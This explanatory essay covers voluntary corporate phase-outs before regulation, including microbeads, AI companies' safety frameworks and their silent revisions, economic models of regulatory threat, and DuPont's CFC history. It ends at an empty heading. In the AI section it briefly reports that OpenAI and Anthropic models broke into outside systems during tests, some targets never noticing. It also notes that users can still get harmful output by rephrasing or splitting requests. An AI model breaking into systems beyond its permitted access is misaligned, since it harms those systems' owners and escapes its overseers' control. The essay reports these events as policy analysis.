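# Voluntary phase-outs of risky AI practices before regulation, and what makes them last

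## What a voluntary phase-out is and how it can end

A voluntary phase-out is a planned end to a product, input or practice that no law yet in force requires. Unilever's withdrawal of plastic microbeads is one example. These tiny polyethylene beads gave face washes and shower gels their scrubbing feel, but scientists and environmental groups feared they were adding to ocean pollution. In December 2012, the company decided to stop using them as a scrub in all its personal care products by 2015 (Associated Press, 2012). According to Unilever's web page *Plastic scrub beads*, it stopped in 2014 and replaced them with ground pumice, cornmeal, silica, apricot kernels and walnut shells.

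Colgate-Palmolive, Johnson & Johnson and sellers of own-brand products such as Target also joined the pledge, according to the law firm Mintz's *Legislative Action to Remove Microbeads from Personal Care Products Intensifies* (2015). The American beauty industry announced a phase-out in 2014, and its trade association later supported a permanent ban, according to the Personal Care Products Council's *Microbeads*. In 2015 state legislators introduced 47 bills against microbeads, nine of which became law, and Congress passed a national ban, the Microbead-Free Waters Act. NOAA, the US ocean agency, says manufacture had to wind down from July 2017 and distribution had to stop by July 2019. By then Unilever had not used the beads for years.

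### What sets a phase-out apart

*Environmental Voluntary Approaches*, by Barth, Brau and colleagues, divides voluntary promises by who sets the terms. A firm can set its own commitment, an industry can negotiate a target with public authorities, or an agency can write a standard and invite firms to adopt it. A phase-out can come about in any of these ways, and it aims to end a practice permanently.

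A moratorium is a temporary stop that ends on a set date or once a stated condition is met, and the company that declares one expects to resume. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated step if a stated condition is met. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of an AI model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Under the commitment, the developer of such a model must make sure that consumers cannot easily get this help from it, and must delay release, or even further development, until the safeguards are ready. A company may sign such a promise and never have to act on it. That is part of its appeal, because people who expect the dangerous capability soon and people who doubt it will ever arrive can agree on the same text.

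An industry code sets common standards for how companies carry on an activity. A chemical company can meet every standard in its industry's code and keep making the same chemicals.

The last distinction, between a voluntary phase-out and early compliance, is the easiest to blur. A company that stops a practice after a legislature has banned it, but before the ban takes effect, is complying early. It is technically ahead of any law in force, but it has chosen only its timing, because the end date is fixed and its competitors face the same duty. New York's law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, has put AI companies in this position throughout 2026. The governor signed it in December 2025 and it takes effect in January 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026). Shortly before a similar California law took effect, the AI company Anthropic separated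 compliance from voluntary commitments. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that can go further than the law or differ from it.

### Five endings

A company's voluntary promise to phase out a practice can end in five ways: a law makes it mandatory, the practice becomes obsolete, the company quietly ignores the promise, the company formally withdraws it, or the practice returns under another name.

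With microbeads, a law only partly replaced the company's promise. The US federal ban covers rinse-off products, whereas Unilever's promise covered all its personal care products worldwide. Where the ban doesn't apply, keeping microbeads out depends on the company's promise or another country's law. Obsolescence is the least informative ending. If a cheaper and better ingredient drives the old one off the market, the company keeps its promise at no cost, and an observer learns nothing about how strong the promise was.

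Companies often quietly neglect their voluntary commitments, at least in the cases where someone has counted. Lu (2025) followed 1,041 firms whose targets for cutting carbon emissions fell due in 2020. Eighty-eight (9 percent) missed their targets, and the targets of another 320 (31 percent) disappeared. The press covered only three of the failures, and Lu found no significant market reaction to a missed target. In AI, twenty companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists eight that had not done so about a year and a half later.

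A company that formally withdraws a promise at least tells people that the promise has ended. In early 2025, Google withdrew its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, citing competition and geopolitics, according to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. Anthropic also gave reasons when it dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did.

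Some commitments end in a way that falls between open withdrawal and neglect. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured part of this gray area in frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which developers of advanced AI set out which model capabilities require which safeguards. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions and compared the changes with the company's own account of each revision. For 64 percent of material changes, the account omitted what had changed, the direction of the change, or both. For 30 percent, it gave no hint of the change. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies left weakenings unannounced more often than strengthenings (70 percent against 52). A language model did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed about a third of it line by line, and no second person coded independently, so the exact percentages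 are somewhat uncertain. The difference between weakenings and strengthenings is more robust, since it appeared in seven of the eight pairs that allowed the comparison.

A company may weaken its published commitment without acting less safely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that a company might tighten its internal rules while simplifying the public document, or might have learned that its first commitment was badly calibrated. Unless the company explains the change, outsiders cannot tell these cases from backsliding.

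Sometimes a company resumes the practice under a new label without withdrawing its promise, for example through a contract that avoids the old term. Wildeford treats Project Nimbus, Google's $1.2 billion contract with Israel, as a sign that the company was already returning to national-security work in 2021, about four years before it changed its pledge. This ending is easy to confuse with regrettable substitution, in which a company keeps its promise to give up a hazard but replaces it with something that turns out to be hazardous too, leaving the public no safer.

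### The test of durability

A commitment is durable if the company still keeps it after the pressure that prompted it has eased, or if an equivalent law has replaced it. Applying this test requires knowing fairly exactly what the company promised and what pressure it faced at the time, whether a scandal, a staff protest or a pending bill. If a company is keeping its commitment while the bill is still pending, it is too early to tell whether the commitment is durable.

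A ban on making a product is equivalent to a promise to stop making it, at least for the territory and products the ban covers, but a duty to publish a policy about stopping is not. Obsolescence technically passes the test for durability but, for the reason already given, counts for little. Neglect, withdrawal and return under another name all fail the test, however good the company's reasons were. Calling a phase-out durable is therefore not praise, since some promises deserve to be broken. Wildeford allows that Google's may have been one of them.

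A company can keep an if-then commitment for years without giving anything up, because the commitment isn't tested until the condition is close to being met. The company's behavior as its models approach the threshold is therefore better evidence of whether the commitment will last than its earlier record.

### Demonstration and verification

People who want a practice to end often ask for a demonstration, which may mean evidence that the practice does harm or evidence that a safer replacement works at bearable cost. A company can have the second without accepting much of the first, as Unilever did. It stopped using polyethylene as an abrasive "in response to concerns", but still maintains that the plastic is safe for people, that it has no observed effect at the concentrations typical of the environment, and that personal care products contribute very little to microplastics in the sea.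 It had half a dozen other abrasives on hand that did the same job.

AI developers are in nearly the opposite position. Many of them agree that future models could be extremely dangerous, but a developer that forgoes a more capable model has no ready substitute. The closest one is the same model with safeguards that work, and the evidence that safeguards work is incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, found that attacks meant to get harmful output from models had become more difficult, but that users could still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

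Verification is a check, by someone other than the company that made the promise, that the company is keeping it. Both kinds of demonstration concern the practice, and anyone can use them once they exist, whereas verification concerns one company's conduct and has to continue for as long as the promise does. Some promises are also much harder to verify than others. A chemist can buy a shower gel and test it for polyethylene, but outsiders can't buy a company's training run to inspect it.

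The promise itself must also be checkable. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator at CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States, writes that government lawyers would strike "believe" and "should" from any agreement with a company. Nobody could ever show that the company had broken a promise worded that way. Checking a promise also requires records. Zhu found that Anthropic publishes an itemized list of changes to its compliance framework but has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers cannot confirm the listed changes.

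### Why AI safety has rested on promises

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering chemistry questions. American state laws define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Only a handful of models exceeded that threshold in mid-2026, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

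Critics object to several of these companies' practices, the most basic of which is making models more capable faster than anyone learns to control them. Some of these critics run the companies, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in September 2026 that the industry must slow its improvement of frontier capabilities. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) presents his statement alongside that summer's incidents. Testing itself had become hazardous by then, because models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during tests, and some of the targets never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

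The decision to release a model is also disputed. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Critics particularly object to publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall them and other people can remove the safeguards. Other complaints concern ordinary use. For example, companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness.

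For most of this period, no US law dealt specifically with these practices. California's governor vetoed a strict bill in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first such law in the country. Shortly before the signing, the computer scientist Stuart Russell complained that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops, according to *What They Are Saying*, a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. General laws did apply, and federal regulators used a 1991 robocall statute to fine a political consultant $6 million for cloning President Biden's voice. But that statute punishes a particular misuse and could not be used to tell a developer when to stop training.

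Part of the delay comes from what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence dilemma. Capabilities change quickly but evidence about their risks accumulates slowly, so a legislature risks entrenching a useless rule if it acts early and acting too late if it waits. Developers also hold much of the relevant information and have commercial reasons to keep it to themselves. In the meantime, companies made voluntary commitments. The Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. New York and Illinois have since followed California, and Illinois is the first state to require yearly outside audits. At the federal level, the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary and carries no penalties.

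### Whether promises lead to law or hold it off

Defenders of voluntary promises say companies can use them to test rules before anyone has to obey them. According to the Carnegie Endowment, companies that adopt if-then commitments try out different ways to measure a dangerous capability and to judge whether security is good enough, and the methods that prove practical can become standards or regulation. Wildeford cites the precedent of aviation, where airlines first adopted safety practices through their own associations and federal rules later built on them. Wildeford also says that judges deciding whether a company was negligent look at what comparable companies do, so a practice that most of an industry has adopted can raise the legal standard for the rest.

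California has written part of AI developers' voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and other developers wrote frameworks of their own. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) then made such frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. Senator Scott Wiener's office described the bill as codifying the companies' voluntary commitments, and Anthropic endorsed it, saying that companies could no longer abandon these practices "quietly". The law requires developers to publish a framework, report serious incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers, but the promise not to build or release a model that is too dangerous remained voluntary. The legislators acknowledged this limit in the act, writing that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care".

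The common objection to voluntary promises is that they delay law, and companies sometimes make them for that purpose, a strategy known as preemption. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested the idea on voters, activists and government officials in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* They asked, for example, about a ban on plastic food packaging, then asked again after describing a promise by half or all of the industry to use 30 or 70 percent recycled plastic. Support for the ban fell. In simulations that Malhotra (2019) summarizes, the side that wanted regulation prevailed in 68 percent of cases when companies promised nothing, in 16 percent when the whole industry made a weak promise, and in 4 percent when the whole industry made a strong one. The number of companies that joined mattered more than the strength of the promise. These results reflect stated opinions rather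 than votes in a legislature, but they give an industry a reason to prefer a weak promise that all its companies make.

It is also unclear whether the public gains much from voluntary schemes. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, which assesses case studies, concludes that the environmental effectiveness of such schemes is often questionable and their economic efficiency generally low.

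Microbeads don't fit the objection well. Congress banned them even though the industry had already promised to stop using them, and the trade association supported the ban. A ban costs little to a company that has already changed its recipes, and it binds competitors that have not. It probably mattered that state legislators kept pursuing the issue despite the promise. Barth and colleagues likewise say that a threat of regulation if the voluntary agreement fails is crucial for negotiating ambitious targets. For AI, Wildeford worries about time. Aviation had decades to turn its customs into rules, while AI systems regularly go from random guessing to superhuman performance on a task in two or three years, so even a short delay may outlast the models a rule was meant to govern.

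## How the threat of a law leads firms to act first

A regulatory threat is the chance, as firms see it, that a binding rule will come if they do not act. A company that takes the threat seriously has a reason to change early, even if no customer rewards it. Economists have tried to work out how much restraint a given threat can produce, and their models also help explain why some of that restraint outlasts the threat.

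### What a firm will pay to avoid a law

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modeled a regulator who offers a polluting firm a voluntary agreement. If the firm refuses, a mandatory rule follows with some probability. The firm accepts any agreement whose certain cost is no more than the expected cost of refusing, which is the probability of the rule multiplied by the cost of obeying it.

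Suppose that restraint at level *a* costs the firm *a*², so each further step costs more than the last. A law would demand level 10, which costs 100, and add 20 in red tape, for a total of 120. If the law has a 50% chance of passing, refusing an agreement costs the firm 60 on average, so it will accept any agreement that costs up to 60, or level 7.7 (the square root of 60). If the chance is only 10%, the firm will pay no more than 12, or level 3.5.

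The regulator gains from a deal too. If the law has a 0.5 probability of passing, waiting for it brings an expected restraint of 5, so any agreement between 5 and 7.7 leaves both sides better off. Segerson and Miceli found that with a single firm such an agreement always exists. There is room for a deal partly because the firm avoids red tape and partly because each extra unit of restraint costs more than the last. A certain restraint of 5 costs the firm 25, while an even chance of 0 or 10 costs it 50 on average, before any red tape.

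A stronger threat generally produces more restraint. Segerson and Miceli found that if the law is likely enough, the agreement can reach the level that is best for society, though this isn't guaranteed. In the example, the firm would agree to the full level of 10 once the probability of the law exceeded 0.83, because it would still avoid the red tape.

### Why a firm might stay when the threat fades

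All of this concerns the decision to sign, but whether the commitment lasts depends on what the firm would decide after the threat has eased. Suppose the probability of a law falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If the whole 60 is a running cost, the firm is now paying 60 to avoid an expected cost of 12, and it will abandon level 7.7.

This illustration is not part of Segerson and Miceli's model. Suppose that 50 of the 60 was for a one-off conversion, such as new equipment or a new recipe, which the firm has already paid for. Keeping level 7.7 now costs only the remaining 10, while giving it up would still expose the firm to an expected cost of 12. The firm would therefore stay at that level until the probability of a law fell below about 8 percent, and for longer if going back to the old practice required a second conversion.

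Two firms can therefore make the same promise under the same threat, at the same total cost, and only one will keep it. After reformulating its scrubs without microbeads, Unilever probably resembled the firm with the one-off conversion. An AI developer that holds back a more capable model is closer to the firm with continuing costs, because it loses revenue for as long as it waits.

### Making a campaign not worth its cost

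Segerson and Miceli take the probability of a law as given, but laws usually pass only after someone campaigns for them. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, a lobbying contest between an environmental group and the polluters determines that probability, and the resulting voluntary agreement is more efficient than the pollution quota it replaces. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) starts one step earlier, with the decision whether to campaign. Organizing supporters and lobbying legislators is expensive. The more firms have already restrained themselves, the less a law would add, and at some point the campaign is no longer worth its cost. Firms that want to preempt a law will restrain themselves just enough to reach that point.

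*Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) gives a formula for how much restraint firms need to show to prevent a campaign for a law. Let *M* be the level the law would demand, *V* the level firms reach voluntarily, *p* the probability that a campaign succeeds and *k* the cost of campaigning. A group that values each unit of restraint at 1 expects to gain *p*(*M* − *V*) from a campaign. It won't campaign if this is no more than *k*, so firms need to reach only *V* = *M* − *k*/*p*.

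In the worked example, with a probability of 0.5 and a campaign that costs 2, the firm can stop at level 6. That costs 36, well below the 60 it would have been willing to pay. The environmental group also does better, because it gets 6 for certain instead of an expected 5 minus the cost of the campaign. Maxwell and colleagues also give conditions under which self-regulation leaves everyone at least as well off, counting the money saved on political influence as a gain.

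Half measures are useless in Lyon and Maxwell's model. If the firm does too little, the group campaigns anyway, and the firm has spent money without buying anything. It therefore does either enough or nothing, with the odd result that a stronger threat can produce less voluntary action. Applying their formula to the worked example with a cheaper campaign, one that costs 0.5, gives the following:

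| Probability that a campaign succeeds | Level needed to prevent it | Cost of that level | Expected cost of doing nothing | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.7 | 3 | 7 | Acts |
| 0.5 | 9 | 81 | 60 | Takes its chances |
| 0.8 | 9.4 | 88 | 96 | Acts |

A firm has reason to act first when a law is unlikely, because preempting it is cheap, and when a law is very likely, because it is nearly certain to pass otherwise. In between, the firm gambles that no law will pass. The more common view, which Segerson (2018) attributes to several scholars in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, is that voluntary approaches work best when accompanied by a strong threat.

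Lyon and Maxwell also considered firms that do not know how much a campaign would cost their opponents. Such a firm may do enough to deter even the cheapest campaign, so uncertainty can increase restraint. They use this to explain voluntary action on issues where no law seems near. Their example is the Chicago Climate Exchange, in which 28 large companies pledged to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 4 percent by 2006 while the Bush administration was rejecting mandatory limits. Lyon and Maxwell acknowledge that companies have other reasons to make such pledges, and one example is not enough to tell which reasons mattered.

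Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They used membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of a law, reasoning that a campaign is easy to organize in a state with many members. Where membership rose, firms reduced their releases. The result fits the theory, but the data were state totals, so the researchers could not tell which firms had made the cuts or why.

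### When the threat falls on a whole industry

A legislature rarely threatens a single company. If it threatens an industry, and the industry can avoid the law without every company's help, each company would prefer to benefit from the others' restraint without restraining itself. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can make a voluntary agreement less likely.

In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2003) illustrated the problem with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants total emissions of 16 and will impose a tax of $4 per unit if the firms do not meet that target voluntarily. Under the tax, each firm would cut to 8 and earn $64. If both firms cooperate, each cuts to 8 and earns $96. If only one cooperates, it has to cut to 6 to meet the target and earns $84, while the other still emits 10 and earns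 $100.

One firm will probably make the whole cut. The free-rider would lose $4 by joining in, and if the other firm left, it would trigger the tax and its earnings would fall to $64. The industry still meets the target and is better off than under the tax. However, the cut costs society more because one firm makes all of it, including expensive reductions that the other could have made cheaply. Dawson and Segerson then showed that the same pattern holds in an industry of many firms, where some take part and the rest free-ride.

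A more ambitious target makes the arrangement fragile. If the regulator wants total emissions of 12, a firm that makes the whole cut earns $36, the same as it would earn under the tax. It then has no reason to prefer the voluntary route, and it becomes just as plausible that neither firm takes part.

Dawson and Segerson assume that the tax is certain to follow if the firms miss the target. If the tax is only probable, free-riding can make a deal less durable. In the first example, the firm that makes the whole cut earns $84. If it quits, it earns $100 if the government does nothing and $64 if the government imposes the tax, so on average it gains by quitting unless the probability of the tax is above 44 percent. If the two firms shared the cut, and the deal ended as soon as either one left, each would stay at any probability above 11 percent. A slightly weaker threat could therefore end the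 deal in which one firm makes the whole cut but leave the shared deal intact.

Industry associations are the usual answer to free-riding, since they can make restraint a condition of membership, as the American chemical industry's association did with its Responsible Care program. But Dawson and Segerson cite a European Environment Agency survey that found a high degree of free-riding by small and medium-sized firms in agreements made through trade associations. The agency thought this might not do much harm to the environmental results but could jeopardize the agreements themselves.

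### The 33/50 program

Economists could study these motives in individual firms through the 33/50 program, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began in 1991. The program asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury. The goals were cuts of one third by 1992 and one half by 1995, from 1988 levels. The agency first invited the 509 largest emitters and eventually 10,167 companies, of which 1,294 joined. Participants had to file a plan for reducing their releases, but the EPA could not enforce the targets.

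Programs like this one offer companies modest technical help and good publicity. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggested that governments may turn to such weak tools when political opposition has made environmental taxes infeasible. The EPA's own figures made the program look more effective. Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 52 percent between 1990 and 1996, compared with 25 percent for the other toxic chemicals that companies had to report. Participants cut their releases of the 17 chemicals by 59 percent and nonparticipants by 43 percent. But the companies that joined might have cut their releases anyway, and the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, already required two of the chemicals to be phased out.

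Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, tried to separate the program's effect from the characteristics of the firms that joined. They followed 319 manufacturers and their 1,257 facilities from 1989 to 1995. They first estimated what made a firm join, then used the result to correct their estimate of how much joining reduced pollution. They estimated that participation cut releases by more than 45 percent of participants' 1990 level, and that 70 to 85 percent of this effect came in the program's first year.

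Other economists found a much smaller effect. Khanna and Damon had earlier put it at under 19 percent, and Vidovic and Khanna argued that it disappeared once they accounted for changes over time that affected all firms. The estimate of 45 percent may well be too high. Innes and Sam measured releases by weight, adjusted for toxicity, and the average participant released nearly eight times as much as the average nonparticipant. If every firm's releases had fallen by the same percentage for reasons unrelated to the program, participants' releases would still have fallen much more by weight, and the estimate could have included part of that difference. In the raw data, the average participant's releases fell by 50 percent between 1991 and 1995 and the average nonparticipant's by 34 percent, a smaller but still substantial gap.

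Companies that joined the program faced lighter enforcement of the Clean Air Act afterwards. Innes and Sam estimated that by 1995, participation had reduced inspections by 37 percent in one model and 26 percent in another, and had made an enforcement action 44 percent less likely. These estimates control for the facility's past pollution and violations. The EPA had announced that participants would receive no relief from normal enforcement, but firms seem to have joined expecting some. Those that had faced an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 were about 12 percentage points more likely to join.

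So part of the threat that moved these firms came from laws already in force. Innes and Sam also found signs of preemption. Firms were more likely to join if they operated in states where the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had more members per resident, and 10 percent higher membership was associated with about 3 percent lower releases. They found no sign that firms joined to attract environmentally minded customers. Their data end in 1995, the program's target year, so they cannot show whether the cuts lasted.

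### Whether a promise weakens support for a law

Preemption works only if people lose interest in a law when companies act voluntarily, and experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that many do. Even the activists, recruited through the conservation group Audubon, became less inclined to seek strict regulation.

In the simulations, a weak promise by the whole industry had about four-fifths of the effect of a strong one. If the cost rises with the square of the restraint promised, as in the worked example, promising 70 percent recycled plastic would cost more than five times as much as promising 30 percent.

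The formula above assumes that campaigners care about how much restraint they get, but the people in the experiments seem to have cared more about how many companies were restraining themselves. If voters and legislators reason the same way, an industry can hold off a law with much less restraint than the formula requires, provided that all its members join. In Dawson and Segerson's example, the regulator counts only total emissions, so a free-rider does no damage as long as someone else makes up the difference. But when an industry is trying to reassure the public, a conspicuous holdout weakens the case that no law is needed, so the other companies have more reason to bring it into line.

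Much of this supports critics of voluntary action. Malhotra concluded that industry-wide greenwashing may be effective. He saw the decision of Juul, the vaping company, to restrict store sales of sweet and fruity flavors as an attempt to head off stricter rules, such as a ban on all store sales or one that included mint and menthol. Delay is a drawback even when the restraint is real. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which models boycotts, self-regulation and public rules together, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays.

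Defenders can answer that political gains give a company a motive for restraint even where customers will not pay extra, as Innes and Sam's results suggest. A modest promise may also be better than a strict law that was never likely to pass. Malhotra proposes that outside bodies audit what companies do and tell the public. If that worked, people might respond to how strong a promise is as well as how many companies sign it, and an industry would gain less from a weak one.

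Even with an audit, a firm could later abandon its promise. Lyon and Maxwell's model excludes this by assuming that a firm cannot reverse its voluntary investment, so preempting a law always brings lasting change. But many promises are reversible. Suppose the firm that holds at level 6 to prevent a campaign pays its entire cost of 36 as a running cost. If the public loses interest and the chance of passing a law drops to 0.1, a campaign costing 2 would bring the environmental group an expected gain of at most 1. The group would not campaign even if the firm gave up its restraint altogether.

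## Chlorofluorocarbons: DuPont's promise of 1975 and phase-out of 1988

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that researchers at General Motors patented as refrigerants in the late 1920s. They do not burn, are barely toxic and were cheap to make, so manufacturers also used them in spray cans and plastic foam and to clean electronic parts. The largest producer was DuPont, an American chemical company that sold them as Freon. In the mid-1970s it owned more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

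In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published a theory of what happens to CFCs in the atmosphere. The gases are so stable that they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where they break down and release chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. A loss of ozone would matter because the ozone layer filters out ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. At the time, nobody had measured any loss.

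### A promise with a condition

DuPont asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years while research settled the question. Its officials pledged to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". The company made the same pledge in a New York Times advertisement on June 30, 1975, which Greenpeace (1997) later quoted against it.

The pledge was an early if-then commitment, like those AI developers made half a century later. DuPont did not say how much damage would count as significant, which research would count as credible or who would decide, so it could judge for itself whether the condition had been met. The promise cost DuPont nothing in 1975, and it strengthened the case for delay by giving legislators who trusted the company less reason to hurry.

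DuPont took the science seriously enough to fund some of it. In 1972, before anyone had linked CFCs to ozone, it invited other producers to investigate what happened to the gases in the air. Nineteen companies formed a research program that eventually spent at least $20 million, according to Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*. One of them worked at the EPA during the phase-out and another for the food-packaging industry, so they are not detached observers. But CFC makers bought full-page advertisements questioning the findings, and a DuPont spokesman warned that industries tied to CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people.

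### Johnson Wax and the spray can

The first company to give up CFCs was Johnson Wax, which bought them for its aerosol sprays. On June 12, 1975, a federal task force announced that it had found "legitimate cause for concern" about the ozone layer, according to White House papers in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. Five days later Johnson Wax, the fifth-largest American maker of aerosol sprays according to NJIT's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*, said it had removed CFCs from its production lines.

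Johnson Wax's New Zealand company also admitted that conclusive evidence of harm was not available, but said it had decided in the public interest not to wait, The Press reported in *Aerosol changes* (1975). SC Johnson, as the company is now called, recalls in *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols* that it left the aerosol business in several countries where it had no alternative ready and gave up a British antiperspirant line that led its market. One rival chief executive shouted at a meeting that SC Johnson's chairman would ruin the industry. But the company's chemists found that propane and isobutane, among the cheapest gases available, could propel most sprays, and the company says it saved millions of dollars. It also bought advertisements to explain the change and planned labels telling shoppers that its cans contained no Freon.

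Gillette and other companies followed, and Oregon banned CFC sprays. In March 1978 three federal agencies banned all "non-essential" uses in aerosols, with manufacture of the sprays to stop that December. Andersen and colleagues write that almost every American company had switched before the ban, which seems too generous. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978) gives the amount released from aerosols as 511 million pounds in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977. Boycotts, state laws and company decisions achieved a lot by cutting emissions about 40 percent in four years, but they left most of the original emissions for the federal ban to remove.

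Propane was a cheap substitute in Europe too, but its low price was not enough to make companies switch. European companies sold CFC-free sprays in the United States after the American ban while denying at home that alternatives were available. Most European governments had declined to adopt a similar ban, and in 1987 sprays still accounted for more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by damage to the ozone layer. American companies would also have lost customers if they had kept using CFCs, and a law was coming.

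The change in spray cans put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. American producers had more factories than they needed, and for over a decade they could not raise prices faster than inflation. Competitors such as Britain's ICI went on selling CFCs for aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American producers lost 20 percent of the world market by acting alone. The experience shaped what DuPont later wanted from governments.

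### DuPont shelves its substitutes

DuPont had started looking for replacements in the mid-1970s. Estimates of its spending range from $3 million or $4 million a year to $70 million over about five years, the figure Falkner gives in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. By 1980 it had identified several candidates, but they were too toxic or too expensive, and customers would not pay more while CFCs were still for sale. Richard Heckert, who later became chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

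A law could have changed that, and for a while one seemed likely. In 1980, after the National Academy of Sciences predicted that CFCs would destroy 16 percent of the ozone layer, the EPA proposed to extend its rules beyond aerosols and eventually ban CFCs. DuPont helped found a trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal. Then the academy lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4 percent, the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules, and DuPont stopped funding its research on alternatives.

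This is what one would expect from the economics of regulatory threats. But although DuPont was still committed to stopping production if evidence of harm emerged, it had given up the work that would make stopping practical. It later estimated that introducing substitutes in volume would take about five years. A company can therefore honor a conditional promise without being prepared to act when the condition is met.

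### The ozone hole and a global cap

In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had been dropping steeply every spring. Models had predicted slow thinning over many decades, and nobody had expected so large a loss. Scientists still disagreed about whether industrial chlorine was to blame, but the image of a hole alarmed the public more than a declining average had.

In June 1986 two DuPont employees, the environmental manager Joe Steed and the atmospheric scientist Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence. Growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the decline in American sprays. The models predicted significant ozone loss under almost every scenario if that growth continued. Steed and McFarland recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior management agreed.

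DuPont announced its new position that September. Joseph Glas, who ran its Freon division, wrote that it would be "prudent" to limit emissions worldwide, although he still saw no immediate hazard at current levels. The company asked for an international agreement, citing trade and fairness between countries. Glas wrote that neither the market nor regulation had provided the incentive to sell substitutes.

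Even a cap implied the eventual end of the product, because few makers of refrigerators or air conditioners would plan their growth around a chemical that might run short. European producers suspected that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes, and they accepted a cap only at levels that let their output keep growing for some time.

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*, it required a freeze at 1986 levels from July 1990, a 20 percent cut by mid-1994 and a further 30 percent by mid-1999. DuPont would have preferred to spread the transition over 20 or 30 years. But it backed the treaty as better than a stricter American law, once US officials assured it that European producers would gain no advantage.

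### Three weeks in 1988

On February 22, 1988, three US senators wrote to DuPont to remind it of its promise from the 1970s. Heckert, by then chairman, replied on March 4. He repeated the promise but said that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On March 15 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over the populated latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere, by roughly 2 to 3 percent since 1969 and by up to 6 percent in winter. On March 24 Heckert wrote to the senators again. DuPont would now seek "an orderly transition to the total phase-out" of CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*.

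DuPont was giving up $600 million in annual sales, about a quarter of the world's CFC supply but only 2 percent of its own revenue. It set no end date. Officials hoped to have alternatives for refrigeration within five years, and a spokeswoman later spoke of the end of the century. "A late conversion is better than no conversion at all," an environmental lawyer said in the Los Angeles Times report *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

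DuPont had already supported a treaty requiring a 50 percent cut in chlorofluorocarbons, so half of its 1988 phase-out was close to early compliance. The promise to eliminate the other half was voluntary, because no government had yet agreed to require it.

### Shared testing and the packaging agreement

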